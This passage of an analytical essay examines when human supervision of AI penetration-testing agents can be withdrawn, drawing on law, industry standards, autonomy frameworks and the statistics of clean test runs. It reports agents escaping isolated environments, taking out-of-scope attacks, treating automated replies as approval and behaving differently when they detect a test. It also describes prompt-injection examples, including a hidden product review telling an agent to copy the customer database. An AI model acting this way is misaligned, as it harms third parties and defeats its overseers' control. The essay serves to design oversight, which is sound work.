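The shop lets anyone who enters an order number and a postcode track a parcel. The flawless tester correctly reports that a neighbour who guessed the order number could see what a customer had bought, and it can calculate how often this will happen. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the retailer weighs easy tracking against its customers' privacy. Two retailers with the same page could reasonably disagree. For example, a bookshop might leave the page as it is, while a pharmacy would probably fix it the same day.

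The retailer still has to make the decision itself, even though a very good AI might predict it, perhaps better than the retailer's own engineers could. Similarly, your neighbour has to ask before he takes your car, even if he correctly predicts that you would lend it to him. Ghanem's claim is likewise about who is entitled to decide, and he doesn't assume that the owner will decide well.

One could object that people can consent once, in advance. In January the retailer could sign a document that lets the tester attack any system the retailer owns, at any hour, using any method whose effects the tester can undo within ten minutes. A flawless tester would keep to those terms, so the human role would end once the document was signed.

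This objection is mostly right, but what the retailer wants can change. If it starts selling medicines in June, it may no longer want a tester to open real orders, which the January document will still allow. Someone has to be able to revise the permission, though that is far less work than approving attacks.

The retailer also can't consent on anyone else's behalf. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's standard, a test that lacks a supplier's or cloud provider's required permission is out of scope, however valuable its findings. The authorisation must identify the agent, give the target's owner a way to verify it, and record how far it may delegate work to other agents. Otherwise the processor could agree to one agent and be attacked by another.

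Ghanem lists decisions that he would always reserve for people:

- changing the specification or an action envelope
- accepting the risk that remains
- retraining or replacing a model
- disabling a safeguard
- signing off an incident

The flawless tester would remove the reason for some items on Ghanem's list. The first two would remain because they reflect what the retailer wants or will tolerate. Retraining is on the list because an attacker might have tampered with the new data, and that reason would disappear if a machine could reliably rule out tampering. A permanent list should therefore probably be shorter than Ghanem's.

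### Answering for what happens

Even a flawless tester can do harm if somebody gives it the wrong instructions. Say the head of security authorises an attack on a warehouse server, not realising that the retailer sold it to a logistics company last month. The only record of the sale is a contract in the finance director's files, so the tester can't know about it. The tester follows its instructions correctly, and the logistics company loses a day's deliveries. The head of security made the mistake, and the logistics company will want to know who authorised the attack and who will pay for the loss.

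Accountability also helps before anything goes wrong. Ghanem points out that people make decisions differently when they expect to have to justify them. The head of security is more likely to check who owns the server if she knows someone may ask her about it later.

A legislature could assign liability differently, as Ghanem accepts. It could make the tester's vendor pay for any damage, but that would only move the responsibility from one group of people to another. It could also create a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault, as New Zealand does for most accidental injuries. If the testers were flawless, there would be few claims, so a fund might be enough, though it would do little to make the head of security more careful.

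The legislature could even make the AI a legal person, as companies already are. But a company has assets and people who run it. An AI agent could not compensate anyone until somebody gave it money or insured it.

### The responsibility gap

An older argument holds that sometimes nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made it in 2004 and called the result the responsibility gap. It runs roughly like this:

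1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns its own behaviour.
3. Therefore nobody is fairly responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

If a real agent goes beyond the retailer's systems and corrupts the payment processor's records, the retailer may truthfully say that it set a proper scope. The vendor may also be truthful in saying that its product had never done this before, as may the company that trained the underlying model in saying that nobody programmed it to do this.

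The first premise looks too strong, though. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, and an employer can't predict an employee's every mistake, but the law often holds both liable. Someone who knowingly releases something unpredictable can answer for that choice. After the incidents of 2026, the retailer could foresee that an agent might leave its scope, even if not how.

A defender of Matthias could fairly reply that this shows only that we can make somebody pay, not that they deserve blame. But the processor mostly needs compensation and an explanation, and neither requires anyone to deserve blame.

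Ghanem sees the gap as a reason to make a person answerable for the system's risks. This works only if that person has real authority, which he says requires information, competence and time. If the retailer names a junior engineer who can't see what the agent is doing and isn't allowed to cancel a test, it has someone to blame but no more control than before. The gap is a bigger problem with present agents than with ideal ones, because it shrinks as agents become easier to predict.

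### Stopping the test

Ghanem's case for a last-resort halt depends on the possibility of an attack. If somebody has poisoned the training data that the agent and its AI checkers share, only a control outside them will still work. This reason does not apply in the thought experiment, because nobody could corrupt a flawless tester.

There is another reason to keep the power to stop a test, and it applies even when the tester is working properly. If the shop's head of security discovers real intruders in the network on the busiest day of the year, she will want every test to stop so that her staff know any attack they see is genuine. Once she withdraws her consent, a tester that carried on would be attacking the shop without permission. Her power to stop a test lasts for the same reason as her power to authorise one, which is that testing needs her consent.

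An automatic device can handle most stops better than a human supervisor. If the agent sends five requests a second and a supervisor takes two minutes to notice a problem, 600 requests go out before she stops it. A filter that blocks forbidden addresses stops the first one. But if the head of security changes her mind about a test, the device can't act on her decision until she enters it.

The person responsible for a test needs a stop button that works, but she doesn't need to watch the test. Someone may have to monitor present agents only because they make mistakes. A flawless agent wouldn't need monitoring, so this requirement can be temporary.

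### Consent in American and British law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. A separate offence covers intentional damage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. A tester who breaks into a database that the retailer's scope document excludes may therefore commit a crime, even though the retailer invited the tester to attack the rest of the site.

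Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control that access and has no consent from someone who is. The offence still applies when the person uses an AI agent, because starting the agent makes a computer do something.

Neither law requires a human tester or human approval of each step. The owner can authorise thousands of automated attacks in advance. But neither law exempts accurate testers from needing permission, so only a legislature could remove that requirement.

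Both laws work less well when an agent leaves its scope on its own. Suppose the retailer authorises a properly limited test and the agent breaks into the payment processor anyway, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is quite possible that nobody has committed a crime, because the main offences depend on what a person intended or knew. The retailer neither intended the intrusion nor knew about it, and prosecutors can't charge the agent. Both laws also punish some reckless damage, but the American offence still requires intentional access without authorisation, and the British one requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

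This is a practical example of the responsibility gap, at least in criminal law. The processor may still be able to sue the retailer for breach of contract or negligence. A human supervisor could matter in such a case, because a retailer that ran an attacking agent with nobody able to stop it would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Rules for card payments, banks and AI systems

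A retailer that takes card payments is also bound by contract to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Requirement 11.4 of version 4.0.1 calls for internal and external penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester must be a "qualified internal resource" or a qualified outside party, and must be organisationally independent.

One could argue that software qualifies as a "resource". But the card industry's guidance describes penetration testing as a manual process that may use automated tools, and it suggests judging testers by their certifications and experience. An assessor could therefore reject a test that nobody supervised, even if it found every flaw. The industry could remove this obstacle by revising its guidance.

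The independence rule is easier for an AI to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Like IEEE 1012, it concerns only organisations, so an outside vendor's agent can satisfy it even if the same model wrote the shop's code.

Banks and other financial firms face a stricter rule under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Those that their regulators select must run a threat-led penetration test on live systems, normally every three years. The testers need proven expertise, a good reputation and professional indemnity insurance. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2025, a team of outside testers must include a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with at least two years each.

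So even the flawless tester couldn't replace those three people. They could presumably let it carry out most of the attacks, since the rule sets who must be on the team but not how much each member does. The requirement will stay in force until the EU changes it, however capable AI becomes.

Ghanem also relies on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar means. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for certain kinds of biometric identification. Otherwise, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A supervisor who can halt the system could meet this requirement without approving each action.

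The article probably doesn't cover the retailer's tester. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety components of critical infrastructure, but not penetration testing. Under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. The duties for high-risk systems also aren't in force yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review.

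For security testing, the AI Act therefore does little to support Ghanem's claim that current rules keep people accountable. Contracts, negligence law and the need for consent support it better, because they apply to the retailer whether or not its software counts as high-risk AI.

### OWASP's four levels

The standards published in 2026 deal with AI testers more directly than these laws do. Version 0.1.0 of OWASP's standard has 173 requirements in eight areas, according to its overview, OWASP's *APTS*. A product can meet the 72 basic requirements, a middle tier of 157, or all 173, which OWASP intends for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous testing. The requirements on autonomy run roughly as follows:

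- At L1 (assisted), a person chooses the target and the technique, and the tool runs one technique at a time.
- At L2 (supervised), the tool can link several steps within one phase of an attack, while a person monitors it and gives approvals.
- At L3 (semi-autonomous), the tool can carry out a complete attack within set boundaries, using kinds of action that people approved beforehand.
- At L4 (autonomous), the tool can run attacks on many targets without intervention.

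OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) requires advance approval of actions at L1 and L2, according to the rule's title, so this duty ends when a company moves up to L3. The basic tier also requires a kill switch, a way to monitor a test and intervene in it, and a human decision before any irreversible action. These requirements have no level in their titles, so they apparently apply at L4 too. If so, an L4 tool could break into the retailer's test copy on its own but would have to ask a person before permanently deleting anything, however good its record was.

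L4 tools should also be able to adjust their own scope as they discover new targets, which is hard to reconcile with consent. If the agent finds that the shop depends on a supplier's server, it can't add that server to the test unless the supplier agrees. OWASP separately requires the tool to check the scope before each action and to enforce it in a way that nothing can alter. The tool can meet all these requirements only if somebody has already given permission to test every system it adds.

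Operators also have a time limit of 15 minutes to respond when the tool needs a decision about exploiting a flaw or moving to another machine, according to a guide to the OWASP standard by Astra Security, which sells autonomous tests. If they don't respond, the tool must default to the safe choice. This would have helped in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, where the agent sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. But if the retailer's agent needed 12 decisions in one night and nobody responded, it could spend three hours waiting.

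An operator can answer promptly and still decide badly. A contributor to the standard pointed out that its rules cover whether an operator approved an action and what record exists, but not how the tool put the question. The log could show "operator approved" even if the screen had highlighted one choice and made the safer one hard to see. The contributor proposed extra guidance on this after Ryan (2026) proposed, in *Add advisory requirement APTS-MR-A01 Goal Misgeneralization and Emergent Misalignment Evaluation Suite*, testing whether an agent has learned a subtly wrong goal. OWASP accepted Ryan's addition in May 2026, but as advice that doesn't affect whether a product conforms. The standard leaves verifying an agent's goals to a future version.

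Nobody has to check that a product meets OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*. OWASP has no certification body and accepts a vendor's assessment of its own product, so a buyer should ask for evidence that the product's kill switch works. Shikhil Sharma, one of two leaders listed on the project's page, is also the founder of Astra Security, though that doesn't make the requirements wrong.

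### CREST's first ten firms

CREST assesses the companies it accredits. Simpson (2026) announced CREST's first accreditation for AI-enabled services on 28 July 2026. By then, more than 50 members had begun the process. The accreditation adds rules on how a company governs its use of AI, and an annex on penetration testing with AI.

The first ten companies to pass CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing were Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

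According to CREST's *AI Hub*, the accreditation is meant to show that companies use AI in testing "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". By that description, even the flawless tester would need a professional to supervise it. The accreditation is optional, even for members, so a company can avoid this duty by not applying. Clients may make that harder over time. In CREST's research, 85% of providers expected clients to demand more transparency about AI.

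CREST may also be describing how its members work now. Simpson (2026) had reported in March that providers use AI mainly for reporting, reconnaissance and analysis, and still rely heavily on people for the riskier stages of a test. If members start to trust agents with those stages, they may press CREST to accept looser supervision.

### More autonomy, stronger stop controls

The Cloud Security Alliance published its standard on 4 November 2026. Its "agent-only" class is looser than the Alliance's other requirements for AI testing systems, because nobody has to approve high-risk attacks while the agent runs. The duties that remain are about stopping the agent:

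- The target's owner must have the power to stop the test.
- The stop must work from outside the agent's own decision process and take effect within a declared time.
- If the agent loses its connection to the people or systems overseeing it, it must suspend its attacks until the connection returns.
- An independent evaluator must see each stop channel work from end to end at least once.

The last requirement is the most useful, because a company can have a stop button for years without learning that it doesn't reach the agent. A stop instruction that has no effect must also show up as a failure, and the agent must then suspend its attacks. Nobody has to watch the whole test, but the retailer needs named contacts who are reachable during it, and at least one of them must be able to stop it.

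A good record can't remove these duties. The standard rules out certification for any configuration in which more autonomy removes the oversight that limits the agent. The Alliance could still change this rule, since it must review the standard at least once a year for changes in what AI testers can do.

Under the standard, a vendor that claims its AI's results can replace part of a human test must say who is accountable for their accuracy and what the customer can do if they prove badly wrong. It must also disclose any professional liability insurance it claims to have. The standard doesn't make anyone liable, so contracts and courts would still decide who pays. An auditor who accepts the AI's results remains responsible for any checks she decides to skip.

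All of this is voluntary for now. Nobody can issue a certificate until the Alliance publishes three companion documents, including the guide that evaluators will follow. A retailer that wants these protections sooner would have to write them into its contract with the vendor.

The retailer should also know that all four of the standard's featured authors work for Terra Security, which sells AI penetration tests. The standard forbids anyone to present a standard "authored or controlled by a market participant" as neutral. The Alliance is independent of Terra, and several of the rules would be inconvenient for any vendor, but on a strict reading the standard doesn't meet its own test of neutrality.

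## When supervision could be withdrawn, and on what evidence

A retailer can drop some supervision, such as having an engineer approve each attack, while keeping a working stop button and a person who answers for each test. If it calls the engineer's approval temporary, it is claiming that the agent will eventually do about as well without it. Evidence could settle this only for a particular kind of action, because the same agent may be safe to leave alone with a test copy but unsafe near the payment system.

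### Five questions about an action

Ghanem sets the highest level of autonomy for an action by five criteria:

- **Consequence** is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. He considers this the most important of the five.
- **Time-criticality** is how urgent the decision is, compared with the time a competent person needs to review it.
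- **Verifiability** is whether there is an independent check for whatever could go wrong. An AI checker counts only if its measured ρ against the acting AI is close enough to 1.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can influence what the agent sees, or whether the action changes the AI's own training data or the checks on it.

An action can run at L4 if its consequence and exposure are low, it can be undone quickly and automatically, and the independent check is strong. If it misses one of these conditions, it can run at L3. An urgent action can also run at L3 if it is either reversible or verifiable. L2 is for actions that are harmful or hard to undo, when there is time for a proper review. If there is no good check and either the consequence or the exposure is high, the AI may only advise (L1).

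Ghanem assigns levels to the four actions below but doesn't score them on each criterion, so the scores are one way of reaching his levels.

| Action | Consequence | Reversible? | Urgent? | Independent check? | Exposure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing in isolation | Low | Yes | No | Yes, the program crashes or it doesn't | Low | L4 |
| Running exploits against an isolated copy | Low, unless the isolation fails | Yes, by rebuilding the copy | No | Yes, the exploit works or it doesn't | Low | L3 |
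| Testing the live shop | High | Only partly | Rarely | For some kinds of harm | High | L2 |
| Changing the scope or specification | – | – | – | – | – | Always human |

The second row would qualify for L4 if isolation never failed. But OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environments and into Hugging Face, so it makes sense to treat the consequence as uncertain and keep someone able to halt the run.

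The third row is less certain than it looks, because a person can easily check whether an attack on the live shop worked, but it is much harder to check beforehand that it won't damage customers' orders. Ghanem settles on L2, but a retailer that thinks it has no good check for such damage should apply the L1 rule, under which the AI suggests the attack and a person carries it out.

The rules can also conflict. Suppose an AI proposes installing a patch on a retailer's live checkout. The patch could do serious harm, but the retailer can reverse it in seconds, has reliable tests for it and expects no interference from attackers. The patch misses only one condition for L4, so one rule permits L3. Another rule points to L2 because the possible harm is serious and there is time for review. Ghanem's example allows L3 if the company tries the patch on a small part of the system first and has both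 fixed tests and automatic rollback, and L2 otherwise. In other cases, a cautious company would take the lower level whenever two rules disagree.

### Read, write, send, spend, delete

The *Security Autonomy Matrix* starts from what the agent does rather than from five scores. It sorts actions into five classes because mistakes in each have different consequences. A wrong read may expose data, a wrong write may be recoverable, nobody can unsend a message, an agent can spend a budget before anyone notices, and a wrong deletion may be permanent. SANS, which trains security staff, has published a short version by the guide's author, Zeltser.

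A test of the live shop can involve all five classes. The agent might open a customer's order, change its delivery address, trigger an email to the customer, buy something with a stored card and delete an account. The retailer could let the agent read at L4 but delete only at L2. When one action covers several classes, the lowest of their levels applies, so a script that reads orders and deletes accounts needs approval.

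This makes the decision easier to enforce than Ghanem's criteria do. The retailer can give the agent a database login that cannot delete anything, whereas no software setting corresponds to "high consequence". The retailer also gets a record of what it has allowed, which many companies seem to lack. In a 2026 SANS survey that the guide cites, 39% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy. Those organisations would find it hard to say what supervision they had withdrawn.

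The classes fit penetration testing less well, because exploits are often meant to make software do something its owner didn't expect. If nobody can predict what a piece of code will do, the guide keeps every class it might touch at L2 and requires a person to inspect each run. Taken literally, this would require approval for each new exploit even on a sealed copy, where Ghanem allows L3. The guide might not apply to the sealed copy, since it only covers work where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. In that case, the main difference between the two frameworks is how much they rely on the copy staying sealed.

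They also treat backups differently. The guide classes killing a running program as a Delete, because restarting it doesn't restore what was in its memory, such as customers' half-finished orders. A backup doesn't change the class, since it may fail when the retailer needs it, but the retailer may still raise the level if it has a good way to recover. Ghanem also allows a higher level when recovery is possible, but for some actions, such as isolating a live server, he requires the company to have tested the recovery first.

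### Autonomy earned by record

Both frameworks let a company change the level later. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* compares this to the training of doctors, who perform procedures under supervision before performing them alone. In one of its invented examples, an agent needs approval to disconnect infected computers from the network. If its decisions are accurate for a full quarter, the person accountable for it may let it act alone on high-confidence alarms, for up to five workstations per incident. Two wrong decisions in a quarter would be a reason to return it to L2 or keep it there.

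How much a clean quarter shows, however, depends on how many decisions the agent made. If it isolated 10 computers and was right every time, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. If it isolated 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%. A company should therefore judge the agent's record by the number of decisions it covers rather than the number of months.

The evidence should also cover what the agent proposed, including anything a person refused. Suppose the retailer's agent asks to attack the payment processor five times in a quarter and the engineer refuses each time. No harm results, but those five requests are the best evidence of what the agent would have done without her. If the log records only completed actions, the agent will look ready for less supervision. Approved requests need checking too, since a tired engineer may have let some bad ones through.

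The vendor can contribute results from its own tests, but it has an interest in the promotion, so somebody independent should check them. The retailer still has to find out how the agent behaves on its own systems. The retailer also needs logs detailed enough to show why the agent acted. Securify's *COAST*, a classification of autonomy in security tools, has separate audit levels for this, because an autonomous system's reasoning is lost without explicit logging.

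For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about how their organisations decide what to trust AI with in software engineering. Nearly all treated human approval as the current default, and many expected to move towards supervision by exception. A consultant who works on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

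He also described a company whose engineers gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and its automatic fail-safe stopped it. The vehicle's earlier record was for a narrower job. The retailer would make the same mistake if it let an agent move from finding flaws to exploiting them because the agent had never caused trouble while finding them.

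Companies can also withdraw supervision without better evidence. A defence specialist in the study said that national law, not technology, kept humans responsible for lethal decisions, and that the law would change quickly in a war. A backlog of untested releases puts a retailer under much milder pressure, but the retailer would still do well to write down its condition for ending approvals before the backlog builds up.

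### How many clean runs?

The frameworks don't supply that condition. Ghanem lets the accountable owner decide what counts as "high" or "low" on each criterion and what value of ρ is acceptable, as long as the owner records the decision. He accepts that this makes companies hard to compare. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* leaves the company to set the numbers of successes and failures and the length of each grant. Bosch and colleagues set no target because they think the right arrangement depends on the organisation.

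Suppose the retailer wants good evidence that its agent takes a harmful out-of-scope action in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. If the true rate is *p* and runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the retailer needs enough runs that an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.*

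Dividing 3 by a failure rate gives roughly the number of clean runs needed to rule out that rate. It takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000. The 200 clean runs that the retailer earlier considered as a condition would rule out only rates above about 1 in 67.

Doing 3,000 runs takes more than eight years at one run a night, or a month with 100 copies of the shop running at once. Model fees come to about $30,000 at ten dollars a run, and the computers and checking the results cost extra.

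A good agent can fail this test by bad luck. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, it has about a 26% chance of at least one harmful action in 3,000 runs. The retailer could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,740 runs for the same confidence. The retailer has to choose the rule in advance, because if it restarts the count after every failure, even a bad agent will eventually produce 3,000 clean runs in a row.

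The runs also have to actually be clean, not just appear so. If the retailer's monitoring detects only half of harmful actions, the retailer needs about 6,000 apparently clean runs. Missed harmful actions are a serious problem in practice, because some of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about three months.

There is nothing special about 1 in 1,000. The rule for keeping an approval, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, gives a better target if we apply it to a whole run. Supervision stops paying for itself once *p* falls below *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). Suppose watching a run costs $45 and the watcher would prevent half of the harmful actions. The evidence the retailer needs then depends on the damage one such action would do:

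| Where the agent runs | Damage from a harmful action | Rate below which watching costs more than it saves | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | $1,000 | 1 in 11 | 32 |
| Live shop | $100,000 | 1 in 1,111 | about 3,300 |
| Live payment system | $5 million | 1 in 55,556 | about 166,000 |

The dollar figures are invented, but they show why one threshold for all testing would be a mistake. Nightly runs would provide enough evidence to withdraw supervision after roughly a month for the isolated copy, but only after about 450 years for the live payment system. The damage figures should also include harm to the processor and other outsiders, which would raise the number of runs required.

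Other industries have the same difficulty. A software architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues works on driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. Showing that a system meets this target through failure-free driving alone would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. He said that his field still lacks the methods to show that a system meets such a target.

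The retailer's easier option is to reduce the damage the agent can do. If the agent's credentials limit the worst loss on the payment system to $50,000 instead of $5 million, the retailer needs about 1,700 clean runs, down from about 166,000. Limiting *L* will often take less work than proving that *p* is tiny, provided the agent can't get round the limit.

### What weakens a good record

All these calculations assume that future runs will be like past ones. That assumption most obviously fails when a new model version is introduced, so the *Security Autonomy Matrix* reopens a grant after any significant change of model. In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack but GPT-6 Astra sometimes did. Even 3,000 clean runs by the older model would have been poor evidence of how the newer one would behave.

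If the vendor changes the model every two months, a retailer that tests nightly gets about 60 runs per version. Sixty clean runs can't rule out a rate of 1 in 21, so live use alone will never produce enough evidence. The retailer will need to run each new version many times on copies of its systems before letting it act alone. Starting over after every small update may be too strict, because most updates probably don't change this behaviour much. But somebody has to show that this is true of a particular update, and it isn't enough for the vendor to call it "minor".

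The record is also weaker evidence when the target is new. If the agent made 300 runs on each of ten test shops, the retailer has 3,000 runs but only ten shops. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the shop, a clean record on all ten is still consistent with failures at up to 26% of new shops. It also matters whether the agent had any opportunity to misbehave. If only 300 of the 3,000 runs gave it a way to reach an outside system, the other 2,700 are almost no evidence of whether it would do so, and the retailer can conclude only that the agent leaves its scope in fewer than about 1 in 100 runs where it has the chance.

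A clean record is even weaker evidence when attackers can choose the conditions. Someone might post a product review containing hidden instructions that tell the testing agent to copy the customer database to another server. Thousands of clean runs on pages without such a review don't show how the agent would respond to one. Penetration-testing agents read untrusted content nearly all the time. For agents that read such content, the *Security Autonomy Matrix* advises keeping costly or irreversible actions at L2 or below, or tightly limiting what the agent can reach.

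It is worth the retailer hiring people to try to trick the agent. But if they fail after two weeks, this shows only that those people couldn't do it in that time, and it doesn't give a failure rate. The retailer should also keep its test cases secret and change them regularly. Ghanem advises this for the flaws used to measure ρ, because an adversary who knows the flaws can prepare for them.

The last problem is that the agent may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it stays within scope only because it recognizes a test copy by the invented customers and lack of real traffic, 3,000 clean runs on copies are no evidence about how it will behave on the live shop, and more runs would not help. Tests can also overstate the risk. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation, so an agent that misbehaves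 on a copy might be more careful with real customers.

More realistic copies help, but the retailer can't be sure they are realistic enough. It can compare the agent's proposals on the copy with those on the live shop while an engineer still approves each target. If the proposals differ, the retailer shouldn't use results from the copy to justify autonomy on the live shop. A match is encouraging but not conclusive, since the agent may also detect that someone is approving its requests. Limits such as an address filter are valuable here because they work the same way whether or not the agent detects that it is being tested or supervised.

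### Bringing supervision back

Suppose the retailer withdraws supervision after its agent completes 3,000 clean runs, and the agent then attacks an outside system on run 3,001. With one failure in 3,001 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 630, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that justified withdrawing supervision, which was that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The retailer should restore supervision while it investigates. If the cause is a faulty scope file, correcting the file may be enough, but if the agent understood the scope and ignored it, the earlier clean runs are much weaker evidence of how it will behave.

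A company shouldn't wait for harm before reducing an agent's autonomy. A new model, a new type of target, a failed filter or a gap in the logs can each weaken the case for autonomy. Autonomy can be reduced automatically, but under the *Security Autonomy Matrix* only the accountable person can increase it. The guide also gives every grant of autonomy an expiry date, in case nobody notices that something has changed. After that date, any action above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the grant, which they must do based on the agent's recent record.

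Dropping to L2 works well for a penetration test, which can usually wait until morning, but badly for urgent defence. If the agent's permission to disconnect servers expired at midnight, it could no longer stop an intruder until the engineer woke up. For such actions, the retailer could instead fall back to a narrower envelope, such as one that covers only the database server. For other work, L2 protects the retailer only if the engineer has time to judge the requests. If several hundred arrived at once, the engineer would approve them too hurriedly to catch much.

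The retailer also needs to know how quickly a decision to restore supervision takes effect. The guide recommends measuring the time from the warning event to the decision, and from the decision to the change in the software. Ghanem wants companies to practise halting the system and to record how long it takes. A retailer that has never tried to put its agent back under supervision may find that its settings no longer allow this.

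Halting the agent may not be enough to make it usable again. The defence specialist interviewed by Bosch and colleagues described an internal test in which planted instructions made a surveillance system "talk about puppies instead of ships". His organisation's only remedy so far is a full reset, which erases everything the system has learned. If the retailer had to reset its agent, much of the agent's record would no longer apply, and the agent would need supervision while it built a new one.

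Someone also has to be able to provide that supervision. Most practitioners in the study described organisations where AI was eroding skills or where nobody was managing its effects on skills. A few reported monitoring or retraining, but none described a fully managed programme. One said senior engineers were becoming more productive with AI while junior ones, who lacked the knowledge to check its output, were becoming less effective. That could leave a company that has enough supervisors today with too few in ten years. The study is small and concerns software engineering in general, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is among penetration testers.

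Before withdrawing supervision, the retailer should therefore work out how much it could restore. Suppose it runs ten half-hour tests a night and keeps one engineer, who spends an hour a night auditing samples. Watching every test would take five hours. If she is the only person who can supervise the tests, her hour would cover two a night, and the retailer would have to cancel the other eight. That may be acceptable for a few weeks, especially if she chooses the two that matter most. The retailer could also pay an outside testing firm to be available at short notice, but the firm's testers would need to have kept practising without the AI.
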